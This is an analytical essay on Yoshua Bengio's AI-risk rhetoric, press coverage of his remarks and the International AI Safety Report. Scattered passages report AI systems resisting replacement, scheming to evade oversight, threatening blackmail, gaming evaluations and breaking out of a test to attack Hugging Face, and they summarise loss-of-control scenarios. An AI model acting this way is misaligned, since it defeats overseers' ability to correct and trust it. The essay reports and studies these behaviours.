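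Bengio had used the image of the mountain road with Turner before he put his family in the car, so comparing the two versions shows what the family adds. In the earlier version, all of humanity is driving into fog, and there may be a dangerous pass ahead that nobody can see. He concluded that politics should slow the car down and that science should find ways to see through the fog or fit the car with safeguards. In 2025 he described the same danger and changed only who was in the car.

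So Bengio's love for his children is not evidence that AI is dangerous. A listener who thinks the road is safe can rightly answer his question by saying that the people beside her are safe too. Parents who refuse vaccines also act out of love, but on a false belief about the risk. Love also doesn't determine which policy to choose. A mother whose child has an incurable disease might want faster AI research for the same reason Bengio wants caution, and settling their disagreement would require estimates of how likely a cure is and how likely a catastrophe is.

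The appeal is much stronger for someone who already believes there is some risk. People find it hard to feel more about eight billion deaths than about a thousand, and thinking of one child can make them give a known risk the weight they would agree it deserves. The passengers also raise a question of consent, although Bengio does not spell it out. A four-year-old has not agreed to the trip, as an adult might in order to reach a prize at the top of the mountain. Bengio made the same point more harshly when he wrote that "we are currently playing Russian Roulette" with the future of all children, since adults are the ones pulling the trigger. One bullet in a six-chamber revolver gives a 17% chance of death, close to the 20% he guessed for catastrophe in July 2023, though he probably did not intend a number.

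The driving image also overstates how much control listeners have over AI. Most of them do not build it and cannot slow it down alone, so Bengio follows the appeal by talking about governments. He told the civil servants that climate policy exists because ordinary people took the problem seriously, and that the same would be true of AI.

While explaining to Wiblin what LawZero needed, Bengio himself asked what would happen if the research did not come fast enough. "I'm going to go back to my children," he said, and added that he could not sit and watch while there was even a 1% chance that everyone would die. This explains why he would attempt a long shot, but it does not help a government judge whether Scientist AI is a good bet compared with other safety research. To argue that it is, he relied on mathematical guarantees, and he admitted in the same conversation that he had not yet published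 the mathematics.

By then Bengio also worried that a small group might use AI to set up a worldwide dictatorship. He told Wiblin this was probably a more likely disaster than loss of control, because he now saw a technical way to prevent loss of control. He therefore wanted his family to have a democracy as well as a future, a wish parents could share even if they thought extinction was far-fetched.

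### Is this an appeal to emotion?

This is plainly an emotional appeal, and in the TED talk it was planned. In *AI Diagrams*, Posavec explains that a design studio hired her to draw "artistic, emotionally resonant diagrams" for the talk because academic language was not enough to convey the urgency to a general audience. A sceptic could fairly object that people who have just watched a small boy learn to read, and then heard that machines might turn against people, are too emotional to judge probabilities.

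The complaint isn't decisive, because Bengio also gave evidence in the same talk that listeners could check. He described an experiment in which a model planned to overwrite its replacement, and measurements suggesting that the length of the tasks AI can complete was doubling every seven months. An appeal to emotion is a fallacy when it replaces evidence about what is true, but Bengio mostly uses his family to argue about what matters. He is open about this. In the civil service video, he said that hearing other people's worst-case scenarios had not influenced him much, and that people who never confront the benefits and dangers emotionally will do nothing.

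He argues that the reassuring view is emotional too. When Remnick asked why researchers had not foreseen the danger earlier, Bengio said it was "more psychologically comfortable" to believe that one's work is good for humanity. According to the 2023 post, people get the energy to do their work from having a good opinion of it. Accepting that the work may be destructive threatens that opinion, so they push the thought aside or settle for a comforting argument. "We don't even allow certain thoughts to arise," he told Goldman, if they threaten a person's idea of who they are. On this account, the wish to think well of his work had already clouded his judgement, and love for his children helped him overcome it.

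This may well be true of Bengio, who is in a position to know, but it is less convincing as an account of everyone who disagrees with him. It fits researchers who build large models for a living. However, Melanie Mitchell, who doubts that the methods can do what their builders promise, has no obvious stake in calling them harmless.

Bengio's feelings may also bias his own judgment. Love can make people overestimate dangers to a child, and he told the host of Silicon Valley Girl that he had been anxious for some time about what would happen to his children and grandchild. He overcame the anxiety by concentrating on what he could do, and then came to believe that he had found a technical solution. By his own theory, he should distrust this belief because it is comforting and concerns the value of his own work. His optimism may still be justified, but other researchers will have to check it.

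In 2023 he offered another explanation for the disagreement, which doesn't involve self-deception. If two statistical models are fitted to the same data and each keeps only the best-fitting explanation, they will agree where data are plentiful but may disagree wildly where data are scarce. He suggested that researchers who commit to one view of AI's future are in a similar position, because nobody has experience of machines more capable than people.

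### "My students are concerned"

On The New Yorker Radio Hour, Remnick asked Bengio whether the warnings from Hinton and Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak might strike people as an old guard complaining about a new generation of scientists. Bengio was 59 and had a grandson of about 18 months, but he did not mention his family in his answer. "No," he said. "My students are concerned, and there are young people who are concerned." He compared the coming battle to the one over climate change, in which many young people are fighting for the interests of future generations.

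Pointing to his students was probably the better answer to that question, since a grandfather talking about his grandson would have done little to dispel the idea of an old guard. The students also know the technology and have careers to lose if the public turns against it, so their worry is some evidence that informed people take the risk seriously. The evidence is weak, because students who choose to work with Bengio are likely to share his outlook, and he gave no numbers.

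The climate comparison works well in one respect, since in both cases older people make decisions whose worst effects would fall on the young and the unborn. A listener without children can accept that as easily as a parent. The comparison is weaker on the science, because young climate campaigners can point to a broad consensus among researchers, whereas AI researchers are divided, as Bengio had already acknowledged to Remnick.

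## The "lost" headline and other stories of regret

Bengio had much less control over the best-known report of his feelings than over the stories he told about his children and grandson. On 31 May 2023 the BBC ran an online article headlined "AI 'godfather' Yoshua Bengio feels 'lost' over life's work", and he has since denied saying he felt that way. Within days other outlets had changed the wording to "regret" and "remorse", and interviewers still ask him whether he is sorry.

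### What the BBC reported

The BBC quoted Bengio as saying "You could say I feel lost." City AM's *AI 'godfather' feels 'lost' over life's work*, a Press Association report of the same interview, includes the words around this sentence. Just before it, he said the situation was "challenging, emotionally speaking, for people who are inside" the AI sector. Just after it, he said that you have to keep going, engage, discuss and "encourage others to think with you". He did not say in this passage what he felt lost about.

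He spent much of the rest of the interview on rules, asking for registration, audits and ethics training, and said it was not too late to improve. Readers who saw only the headline would have learned of his distress but not his proposals.

### What exactly he denied

Bengio responded in his August 2023 blog post about his change of mind, which opens with the headline. He called it "a statement I never made, not to the BBC nor to any other media". He then gave what he had "actually said", a longer version of the sentence that came before "You could say I feel lost". In this version, he said the situation is emotionally challenging for insiders, especially if, like him, "you've built your career, your identity" around doing something useful and good for society, humanity and science. He did not mention the "lost" sentence.

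A video the BBC also posted, apparently from the same interview, gives some support to his longer version. According to the caption to the BBC's *'AI godfather' likens his emotions to atom bomb inventors*, he found the matter challenging "especially after building his career around bettering society". So he probably did say the words that the article left out. But they don't help his case much, because they are about his career and identity, and therefore about his life's work. Including them would have made the headline look better founded.

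His denial can mean several things. He may be rejecting only the headline's link between "lost" and his life's work. The BBC's headline puts quotation marks around "lost" and his nickname, but not around "over life's work", so that part was the BBC's own summary. He could have said that he felt lost, perhaps about how to respond to the danger, and objected when the BBC applied the word to his whole career. This reading fits the post's wording, since he quotes and denies the headline. But it would make the post a little evasive, because readers who see "What I actually said" followed by a sentence without "lost" will assume that he never used the word.

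The BBC may also have misquoted him, since reporters sometimes mishear people or run separate remarks together. People also say "you could say" when they half-accept someone else's word. If the interviewer had asked whether he felt lost, and he had agreed out of politeness, the quotation would be accurate but give a poor idea of what he was thinking. There is no evidence that this happened.

Or Bengio may have misremembered. He was writing some ten weeks later, he had given several interviews that week, and a passing phrase is easier to forget than a thought he had been considering for months. He seems to have remembered the neighbouring sentence well, although he may have checked it against the video.

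He was most likely rejecting the headline's summary, since this explanation assumes no error beyond loose wording in the headline. Audio of the whole interview would show whether he said the sentence and what question he was answering. No full recording, transcript or reply from the BBC has come to light.

The headline is closer to Bengio's own account than his denial suggests. He explained in the same post that he had been "in the process of changing my mind about something very personal", which was whether his work was aligned with his values. His research had aimed to close the gap between existing AI and human intelligence, and he now wondered whether that was beneficial or dangerous. Most people would call this doubt about one's life's work. But "lost" is misleading because it suggests that he did not know what to do next, when he had signed two public statements that spring and was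 telling the BBC which laws he wanted.

### From "lost" to "regret"

The American business magazine Fortune published its version on the same day. Pringle (2023), in *One of A.I.'s 3 'godfathers' says he has regrets*, kept the whole quotation in the body of the article, including the part about carrying on. The headline said that Bengio had regrets over his life's work, but he uses no such word in the remarks Fortune quotes. The article also reports that he was questioning his life's work and was unsure of his direction and identity, but this is a paraphrase. Landymore's headline for the technology site Futurism, *Man Who Helped Invent Modern AI Is Now Wracked With Regret*, went further, and appeared under the label "Inventor's Remorse". The article itself is milder, describing Bengio as "starting to feel a little blue" and keeping the rest of the quotation.

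City AM, a London business newspaper, was more careful. Its headline used "lost" but not "regret", and its second sentence was about registration and ethical training. Ireland's Business Post began *'I feel lost'* with the same two sentences but cut "You could say" from the quotation in its headline. Those three words made the remark tentative, and Bengio's reputation for measured speech rests on such qualifications.

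The Batch, a newsletter for AI developers, left out his remark about carrying on. Its item, *Bengio, Too, Anxious About AI Risks*, reports that he "expressed regret over his life's work" and had begun to question its value. It ends with a wish that he find fulfilment in the next phase of his career, which reads as if he were retiring.

Because Bengio's quoted words did not say what he felt lost about, each outlet could supply its own explanation:

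| Outlet | Word for his feeling | What the feeling was about | Remark about carrying on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fortune (Pringle) | "Regrets", "lost" | His life's work; in a photo caption, the direction of AI | Kept |
| City AM | "Lost" | His life's work | Kept |
| Futurism (Landymore) | "Regret", "remorse", "lost" | His life's work | Kept |
| The Batch (*Bengio, Too, Anxious About AI Risks*) | "Regret", "anxious", "lost" | His life's work; AI's potential for misuse | Dropped |

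"Regret" had some basis in the interview. According to Landymore, Bengio told the BBC that he would have put safety ahead of usefulness if he had known how fast AI would develop. Tech Newsday's *AI pioneer expresses regret for not prioritizing safety during AI advancement* (2023) reported this as "remorse". That word is too strong, because it implies guilt over something a person knew, or ought to have known, was wrong, and Bengio's point was that he had not foreseen the pace. These reports also paraphrase his remark, so they don't show how firmly he put it.

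The other likely source of "regret" is Geoffrey Hinton. On 1 May 2023 The New York Times reported that Hinton had left Google and that a part of him regretted his life's work. When Bengio spoke to the BBC four weeks later, journalists could fit him into the same story. The Batch called him "another" pioneer expressing regret, and Landymore wrote that Hinton had been through "a similar personal reckoning". The two men agree about the danger, but Hinton had said that he at least partly regretted his work, while Bengio had said that his situation was emotionally hard.

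The comparison with nuclear weapons changed in a similar way. In the BBC's title for the video, Bengio compares his emotions with those of the people who invented the atom bomb. In Landymore's article, he and Hinton both liken their work to the bomb itself. Landymore's version is much more damning, since a scientist can share the physicists' unease without believing he has built a weapon.

That October, Bengio discussed attention-grabbing headlines about AI in the interview with the science writer Susan D'Agostino about a "humanity defense organization". The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2023) published the interview under a headline that began "AI Godfather".

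### The godfather who has second thoughts

The nickname "godfathers" for Bengio, Hinton and LeCun is slightly older than their Turing Award, although Pringle writes that they earned it when they won the award in 2019. The list of press coverage on Bengio's website includes a Bloomberg headline from 2 February 2019, "Deep Learning 'Godfather' Bengio Worries About China's Use of AI", and the award was announced in late March.

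The story of the worried creator is older too. Mila's *Yoshua Bengio, one of the fathers of AI is worried* dates from November 2018, when he was objecting to talk of an AI arms race. The list on his website also has a Gulf News headline from April 2019, "He helped create AI. Now, he fears 'killer robots'", from when he was campaigning against autonomous weapons. Newspapers were already presenting him as an inventor alarmed by his invention four years before he came to fear a catastrophe. His worry in 2023 was new and much larger, but headline writers could describe it in almost the same words.

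Broadcasters used the nickname from the start of his warnings. CBC put "AI 'godfather'" in the title of its *Front Burner* episode three weeks before the BBC article, and introduced Bengio and Hinton as two researchers warning about the technology "they pioneered". A producer would probably like the nickname because listeners learn from one word that the guest understands the machines and bears some responsibility for them.

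The nickname is poor evidence for what Bengio says, because LeCun shares it and thinks the fears are misplaced. It can also mislead readers into thinking the godfathers agree. Pringle opens the article by saying that all three "aren't thrilled" with how AI is developing and have turned to warning the industry, but later reports that LeCun rejects calls for delay and is far less worried. A reader who trusts the godfathers' authority would still need to look at their arguments to decide which one to believe.

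Some versions inflate his role. The Diary Of CEO's *Creator of AI* (2025), an independent podcast released that December, gives him sole credit in its title for a field that researchers were already working on in the 1950s, before he was born. Even deep learning was the work of many people, including Bengio.

Other journalists compare Bengio to the scientists of the Manhattan Project, the American programme that built the atom bomb. *The Power List*, from the Canadian magazine Maclean's, calls him and a fellow pioneer "modern-day Oppenheimers", after Robert Oppenheimer, who directed the laboratory that designed the bomb. The introduction to *Podcast with Yoshua Bengio on Why AI Labs are Playing Dice* compares him more precisely with the project's physicists who later opposed the hydrogen bomb.

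The hydrogen bomb is the better comparison. The physicists who opposed it were objecting to the next, far more powerful weapon, as Bengio objected in the pause letter to training systems more powerful than GPT-4. A scientist can oppose the next step without regretting the earlier ones. In 1949 Oppenheimer opposed a crash programme to build the hydrogen bomb, and in 1960 he told reporters in Japan that he did not regret his part in the technical success of the first bomb. Both comparisons are unfair to Bengio in one respect, because the physicists knew they were making a weapon, while he was trying to understand intelligence and hoped to help medicine and the climate.

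The story of the repentant inventor can also flatter him. Maclean's describes Bengio as "our best hope of staving off apocalypse", because he changed his research to deal with the problem. By January 2026, Goldman's headline had the "godfather" finding a fix and becoming more optimistic, though it was gloom that had made the nickname so popular. Such coverage presents Bengio as the man who will remove a danger he helped to cause, but that is no reason to expect Scientist AI, his proposed safe design, to work.

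Bengio has encouraged some of the press interest in his feelings. He responded to a headline about them with a long essay on the same subject, and in later interviews he described how the danger struck him when he thought about his children. This makes it hard for him to object to that interest, though he can reasonably complain that the BBC attributed words to him that he didn't say.

### What he regrets

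On 5 September 2024, CBC Radio's *The Current* broadcast an interview called *Does Yoshua Bengio regret helping to create AI?* According to the programme note, he helped to create AI "and now he wishes he'd included an off switch".

That is the producers' description, and it is odd. Bengio helped develop a method, so there was no single machine in which he could have installed a switch, and the owner of a computer can already turn off the AI running on it. He worries about a future system that is capable enough to prevent this, or that has copied itself elsewhere. Nobody has solved the research problem of making an off switch that would still work then, so he could not have left it out by oversight. The note may loosely mean that he wishes he had worked on control earlier, which would be a much smaller confession than regretting that he helped create AI.

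Headlines have conflated three attitudes a scientist can have toward his work. He may wish he had not done it. He may stand by it but regret that he was slow to notice where it could lead. Or he may doubt whether to continue in the same direction, which need not involve regret.

Bengio plainly expressed doubt about his direction in 2023, and he told his readers that this was what he had been trying to explain to the BBC. The doubt did not last long. In June he said he would redirect his research, and he has since founded LawZero and worked on safety. When CBS News interviewed him in November 2026, he called the change "a big pivot" and sounded sure that it was right.

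Bengio has repeatedly expressed regret, in much the same terms, that he paid attention to AI risk so late. In the 2023 post he wrote that he had been "wrong and short-sighted" to ignore that AI is dual-use, meaning that people can use it for good or for harm. Bengio, who had spent his career publishing research for anyone to read, added that it had never crossed his mind that some knowledge might be dangerous or that some code should not be in everyone's hands. On The Diary Of A CEO he said, "I should have seen this coming much earlier".

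Bengio does not appear to have said that he wishes he had never worked on deep learning. When CBS asked how he felt about his past work, he said that he had learnt a lot and that it had been exciting, before adding that he "should have seen some of the most serious risks earlier". He said that, like most people, he had concentrated on the good side of his work and not enough on its possible consequences. Asked about his original aim of understanding intelligence, he said that the field had succeeded "beyond our expectations". He would probably have answered differently if he regretted the research itself.

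The nearest he has come is a passage in the 2023 post about the pain of admitting that he and his colleagues might have helped to build something "greatly destructive". He wrote of this only as a possibility because he thinks the outcome is still open. His work will have helped to produce something valuable if people bring AI under control, but he will have reason to regret all of it if they fail. Even then, Hinton's consolation, which Pringle quotes, might apply to him too: "If I hadn't done it, somebody else would have."

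These attitudes lead to different advice for other scientists. If the work itself were the mistake, nobody should do research of that kind. Bengio does not believe this, and in 2023 he corrected Remnick for suggesting that the pause letter asked for it. If the mistake was to pay attention too late, researchers should consider the consequences before they go further. Bengio gave similar advice when CBS asked what people building new models should think about. He said they should look honestly at their work and whether it matches their values, and that anyone who cares about humanity and democracy should reconsider what they are doing now. They have less excuse than he had, because few people at the leading laboratories still think human-level AI is decades or centuries away.

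## The International AI Safety Report and how broadcasters introduced him

In November 2023, five months after the BBC's "lost" headline, the governments at the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park, north-west of London, agreed to support a review of the science on AI risks, and Britain chose Bengio to chair it. The review became the International AI Safety Report. The job might have changed how journalists presented him, from an inventor with second thoughts to the head of an international scientific body. It might also have restrained him, because the report has to stay neutral on policy and he had spent that year asking for laws.

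### From Bletchley to the second edition

Bengio explained the task in a June 2024 blog post, *The International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI*. He and his colleagues would gather existing evidence and arguments about the safety of general-purpose AI, which can do many kinds of tasks, as chatbots can.

They produced an interim version in six months, in time for a May 2024 summit in Seoul. Seventy-five experts contributed to the report, which had the same title as the post, *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI* (2024). Bengio kept companies out of the drafting to avoid conflicts of interest, but invited them to send evidence for the next version because they do much of the research.

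The first full version, *International AI Safety Report* (2025), came out on 29 January 2025, shortly before a summit in Paris. It had 96 contributors, and companies including Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft reviewed it. Part of it was already out of date because the writers had stopped work on 5 December, before OpenAI announced test results for a new model, o3. Bengio added a note about a breakthrough on a test of abstract reasoning that "many experts, including myself, thought was out of reach until recently". Progress had surprised him, as it had with GPT-4. He also wrote that there was still no information to confirm or rule out major new risks.

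Short updates followed in October and November 2025. The second full edition, Bengio, Clare and colleagues' *International AI Safety Report 2026*, appeared in February 2026 with guidance from more than 100 experts. The United States had nominated a Commerce Department official to the advisory panel for both earlier versions, but the country is not on the 2026 list, which still includes the other 29.

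Britain still runs the project. At the 2025 launch, the UK government (2025) promised to provide the secretariat until the report had a long-term international home. A year later, the staff still came from Britain's AI Security Institute and Mila.

### The chair's powers and the rules on dissent

The rules in the UK government's *International Scientific Report on Advanced AI Safety* (2024) give the chair the power to decide the scope, appoint the writers and senior advisers, and make the final decision on the content, including the wording. Governments and international bodies nominate an Expert Advisory Panel, which comments on drafts but has no veto.

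Mila's *Launch of the First International Report on AI Safety* (2025) describes all 96 experts as nominees of countries and international bodies. The list of contributors shows that only 33 were. The others were Bengio and 62 writers and advisers, whom the rules allowed him to choose.

Bengio chose some people who disagreed with him. Hinton and Stuart Russell, who share his fears, were senior advisers, but so was Arvind Narayanan, a Princeton computer scientist who wrote a book with Sayash Kapoor attacking exaggerated claims about AI. Kapoor was one of the report's writers. Another adviser was Alondra Nelson, whom Petty had named on Democracy Now! among the women who had warned early about existing harms. LeCun did not take part, although Meta, his employer at the time, reviewed the text.

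When panel members disagree, Bengio and the secretariat first look for a consensus. If they cannot find one, Bengio decides, and members who still object can have their views printed in a footnote or an appendix. Both objections in the interim report's appendix came from Ciarán Seoighe, Ireland's nominee. He found the tone "excessively negative" and worried that readers would think the outlook was bleak whatever anyone did, which might lead policymakers to take less notice. He also wanted more on the effects of AI on education and democracy, and called the neglect of human rights assessments a significant omission.

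The contents page of the 2025 report lists no appendix of this kind. Seoighe discussed that version in Silicon Republic's *‘The stakes are high’*, saying it acknowledged AI's benefits but that its job was to address the question "what can go wrong?" His remark defends the choice of subject but does not answer his earlier complaint about tone.

The rules provide no similar procedure for writers who disagree with one another. Instead, the text must state where experts agree, and where and why they disagree. In both the interim and the 2025 versions, the contributors write that they "continue to disagree on several questions, minor and major". Readers cannot tell which of the 96 experts hold which view.

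The rules also forbid policy recommendations, and the 2025 and 2026 editions both repeat that they make no specific ones. The interim report does make a vague one. Its conclusion invokes the precautionary principle to argue for an "urgent need to broker consensus" and for devoting money and effort to studying and reducing the risks. Bengio makes the same kind of argument in his own name.

The 2025 International AI Safety Report describes an "evidence dilemma", in which governments that act on limited evidence may adopt useless or unnecessary measures, while governments that wait may be unprepared when harm occurs. Bengio favors acting early, but the report does not choose between acting early and waiting.

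### Loss of control in the report

The 2025 report defines loss of control as a hypothetical future in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control, with no clear way to regain it. According to the report, experts broadly agree that current systems are not capable of this, but they are split over what will happen in the years ahead. One group finds the idea implausible, while another thinks it will probably happen. A third group puts the chance lower but thinks the harm would be so severe that the risk deserves attention. This last view is close to Bengio's argument about a 1% chance.

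The International AI Safety Report then asks two questions. The first is whether future systems will have the capabilities to undermine human control. The report lists ten that researchers have proposed, including the ability of systems to deceive, hack, persuade people and copy themselves, but nobody knows which combination would be enough. It cannot rule out that AI will have these capabilities within several years if progress is extremely rapid, but considers this unlikely otherwise.

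Some early evidence came from an outside organisation that tested OpenAI's o1 model and reported that it had the basic capabilities for simple "scheming", which means pursuing a goal by evading human oversight. The International AI Safety Report adds that words like "scheming" do not imply that a machine is sentient or thinks like a person.

The other question is whether an AI system would use such capabilities against people. It might do so because someone instructs it to or because it is misaligned. Mild misalignment had already occurred, as when an early chatbot told a philosophy professor, "I can blackmail you, I can threaten you." Researchers had observed a more worrying kind, in which a system only appears to behave well, mainly in artificial experiments.

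The report also covers a "passive" loss of control, which can happen without a hostile machine. People might hand over important decisions to systems too fast or complicated to check, or trust them so much that they stop checking. Competition makes this more likely, because a company that insists on human review may fall behind one that does not.

The second edition of the International AI Safety Report found that it had become more common for models to distinguish tests from real use and to exploit loopholes in evaluations, so dangerous capabilities could go unnoticed before release. The edition came out five months before OpenAI's agents broke out of an evaluation and attacked Hugging Face.

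### What Bengio said in the same weeks

A week after the launch, Bengio spoke to Sky News. Clarke (2025) gives a written account in *AI arms race 'risks amplifying the existential dangers of superintelligence'*, but it is unclear how much of the interview Sky broadcast. Bengio told Clarke that the effort was going into winning the race rather than making sure "we are not going to build something that blows up in our face". He said military and economic races led to cutting corners on ethics, responsibility and safety, and that this was "unavoidable".

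The International AI Safety Report says that competition "can" lead companies and countries to accept larger risks, and that it "may" lower the chance that anyone does enough work on safety. Bengio went further and described corner-cutting as unavoidable. He presumably meant that it was unavoidable without the rules he was asking for, since those rules would otherwise have little point.

On 6 February he presented the report at the École Normale Supérieure in Paris. The Standard's *International report warns against loss of control over AI* (2025), an AFP story in a Kenyan newspaper, quotes him as saying that "proof is steadily appearing of additional risks", such as biological attacks and cyberattacks. The report's wording is weaker, referring to "evidence" that is "gradually emerging". If Bengio was speaking French, the difference may come from the translation, because *preuve* can mean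 proof or evidence. AFP also reported that he feared a loss of control in the longer term, which is no more alarming than what the report says.

The International AI Safety Report states that some experts take seriously outcomes as severe as the "marginalisation or extinction of humanity". This is blunter than the wording Bengio had preferred on the radio in June 2023, "catastrophic for humanity".

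The report differs most from Bengio's broadcast remarks in how it treats people who want machines to take over. On a podcast in autumn 2023, Bengio said that this idea gave him the creeps and that acting on it should be a crime. The report calls it an "ethical view" that some AI researchers have expressed. It quotes an unnamed founding figure of modern machine learning, who said that "we should not resist succession", and does not condemn him. Bengio had the final say on the wording, so this neutral description is fairly good evidence that he kept his own opinions out of the text.

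### Introductions before and after the appointment

If chairing the report changed Bengio's public image, the change should show in how journalists introduced him. The table compares three introductions from before November 2023 with five later ones. Only the Democracy Now! and New Yorker Radio Hour introductions are spoken. The rest are programme notes and articles, including a Time profile for comparison with print. "n/a" means the role did not exist yet, and a dash marks an unconfirmed detail.

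| Introduction | "Godfather" | Turing Award | Most cited | Mila | Pause letter | Report chair | LawZero founder |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CBC, *Front Burner*, May 2023 (programme note) | Yes | No | No | Yes | Yes | n/a | n/a |
| Democracy Now!, June 2023 (spoken) | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | n/a | n/a |
| The New Yorker Radio Hour, June 2023 (spoken) | Yes | Yes | No | No | Yes | n/a | n/a |
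| Time, September 2024 (print) | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | n/a |
| Sky News, by Clarke, February 2025 (article) | Yes | No | No | No | No | Yes | n/a |
| AFP in The Standard, February 2025 (article opening) | No | Yes | No | No | No | Yes | n/a |
| BBC World Service, *The Interview*, June 2025 (programme note) | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | No | No | No |
| AFP in The Straits Times, September 2026 (article) | Yes | — | — | — | — | No | — |

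Two of the entries are generous, because CBC's note mentions that Bengio was calling for a pause but not that he had signed the letter, and Clarke calls him the report's "author" rather than its chair. The New Yorker Radio Hour gets a "No" for Mila because Remnick named the institute only when he signed off.

The nickname "godfather" appears in all three of the earlier introductions and four of the five later ones. Of the later five, those from AFP, Sky and Time mention the report. AFP had an obvious reason to include it, since Bengio was presenting it that day. Sky's interview also came close to the launch, but Bengio was in London to receive the Queen Elizabeth Prize for Engineering with other AI pioneers, and Clarke led with the panic over DeepSeek, a cheap Chinese rival to American chatbots. The Time profile also called Bengio "a sober voice on extreme risks".

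Even when Clarke mentioned the report, it did little to change the story. He called Bengio its author, which made a review by 96 people sound like one man's opinion, and he described none of its findings. He then told readers that not all the godfathers were so concerned, and turned to LeCun. The technology site TechRadar retold the interview in *'AI Godfather' sounds the alarm on autonomous AI*, and its opening used the nickname and left out the report.

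The BBC's programme note of June 2025 is better evidence that chairing the report did not transform Bengio's image. It introduces him as a godfather of AI, a Turing Award winner and the founder of Mila, but does not mention the full report, published less than five months earlier. It also omits LawZero, which he founded that month, although it describes the sort of AI LawZero hopes to build. AFP's interview of September 2026 leaves out the report too, seven months after the second edition.

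A clearer change is that all three of the 2023 introductions mention the pause letter or his call for a pause, while none of the four later ones that can be checked do. His role as chair may have replaced the letter as a reason to interview him, but the letter was also only about two months old in May 2023 and was no longer news by 2025.

The counts are small and mix different kinds of introduction. A programme note has only a few sentences to attract listeners, so it may omit credentials that the presenter gives on air. James Copnall, who interviewed Bengio for the BBC World Service, may well have mentioned the report. The table has no spoken introduction from after the appointment to compare with Goodman's and Remnick's. It also lacks CBC's *The Current* from September 2024 and CNBC's podcast from February 2025, either of which could change the counts. Nobody has confirmed a launch interview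 on the BBC, CBC or CNN, though there has been no thorough search for one.

On this evidence, Bengio's role as chair gave journalists another credential to mention when the report was in the news. At other times they mostly went back to calling him a "godfather of AI".

### A neutral report with a campaigning chair

Bengio kept campaigning after his appointment. In July 2024, two months after the interim report, Time asked him about moving from pure science to a "policy advocacy role". He said he was still doing science but also spending a lot of time on "the political questions, regulation, talking to the media". Asked whether it was ethical to make the most advanced models more capable, he said it was acceptable if safety kept pace, but he thought the leading companies were not managing this. He was then preparing a report on the risks of those companies' products. That year he also publicly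 supported California's SB 1047.

He did the same in 2026. In *Yoshua Bengio: ‘The ball is in policymakers’ hands’*, a Transformer interview about the second edition, he argued that an international agreement was "in the rational interest of various countries", as it had been with nuclear weapons. The report doesn't recommend such an agreement, but a reader could easily mistake his opinion for one of its findings.

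The 2024 rules require the report to be neutral but don't restrict what the chair says elsewhere. Disclaimers in the 2024 and 2025 editions state that the report does not represent the chair's views, and the 2026 disclaimer states that it does not "necessarily" represent them. The chair has the last word on every sentence, which is consistent with these disclaimers if he uses that power to describe the field's views rather than his own.

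Most people who know enough about AI risk to chair such a review have already taken a position on it, and readers can at least allow for a bias they know about. Bengio wrote in the interim report that balance had been "especially important" to him, and he thanked the British government for agreeing that the scientists would have complete independence. The passages on loss of control are better evidence of balance than these statements of intention, because they fairly present views he rejects.

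Even with the disclaimer, a minister who dislikes Bengio's politics has an excuse to ignore the report, however fair it is. The chair also decides what the report covers and who writes it, which gives him influence that would not be visible in any single sentence.

The 2025 report had separate sections on bias, privacy, copyright and the environment. The second edition, in 2026, leaves these subjects to others, including a new United Nations scientific panel on AI, and focuses on "emerging risks" from the most capable systems. It still covers fake sexual images, scams, jobs and human autonomy, so it is not confined to distant dangers. Avoiding overlap with the UN is a sensible reason to narrow the scope. But the change gives some support to Petty's complaint about which harms get attention, and it goes against Seoighe's request for more on human rights.

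Bengio had told Time that concern about extreme risks did not crowd out other concerns. He pointed out that the EU's AI Act and President Biden's executive order both covered all the risks. The order is no longer in force, and his defence applies less well to a single document, which has limited space and has to leave things out.

LawZero creates a more ordinary conflict of interest. The second edition assesses technical safeguards, and LawZero is developing one. Two of its funders, Canada and Germany, also nominate panel members. There is no evidence that these ties have influenced the report, and the second edition came out before the two governments announced their grant. The rules call for transparency about contributors' interests, and the report lists LawZero among Bengio's affiliations. But the rules do not specify when a chair should stand aside, for instance while the writers assess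 his own organisation's approach.

### The comparison with the climate panel

People often compare the report to the work of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN body that reviews climate science. The UK government made the comparison from the start, when it announced the report's principles and said they were "inspired by best practice in similar initiatives such as those of the IPCC". Both Bengio and Mila have repeated it.

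The comparison with the IPCC holds up fairly well as a description of the work. Both bodies review existing research instead of doing their own, use experts nominated by governments, and leave policy to politicians. The main difference is who approves the text. IPCC member governments must agree on its summaries for policymakers line by line. This is slow, and a full round of IPCC reports takes years, but governments find it hard to disown a sentence they have accepted. No government has to approve the AI report, so its writers could finish the interim version in six months, and the absence of the United States did not stop the second edition. But without that approval, governments can also ignore the report more easily.

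The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI Input* (2025) suggested a compromise for the new UN panel. An advisory council could change a report's wording if two-thirds of its members agreed to each amendment. It would aim for consensus on the final text but could approve it by the same majority. The interim AI safety report had a panel of 32, so under this rule Seoighe would have needed the support of 21 other members to soften its tone. Under the interim report's actual rules, panel members could not overrule the chair, however many of them agreed.

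The science is also less settled than climate science. Climate scientists can compare their models with more than a century of temperature records, whereas nobody has observed the loss of control that the AI report describes. The report is allowed to use sources that haven't been peer reviewed because the field moves so fast, and some of its evidence on loss of control came from tests that OpenAI carried out or commissioned. The IPCC often attaches a probability to a finding, but on loss of control the AI report could only set out three incompatible opinions. It is reasonable to call the report an IPCC for AI when referring to its procedure, but misleading if the name suggests a similar degree of agreement.

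The climate panel has also had trouble with an outspoken chair. In 2010, a council of national science academies reviewed how the panel worked, after errors in one of its reports and criticism of its chair, Rajendra Pachauri. The council recommended a strict conflict-of-interest policy and guidelines on who could speak for the panel and how. The 2024 rules for the AI report contain no guidelines on public statements. Bengio could reasonably adopt some without giving up his campaign, by making clear in each interview when he is speaking as chair and when for himself.
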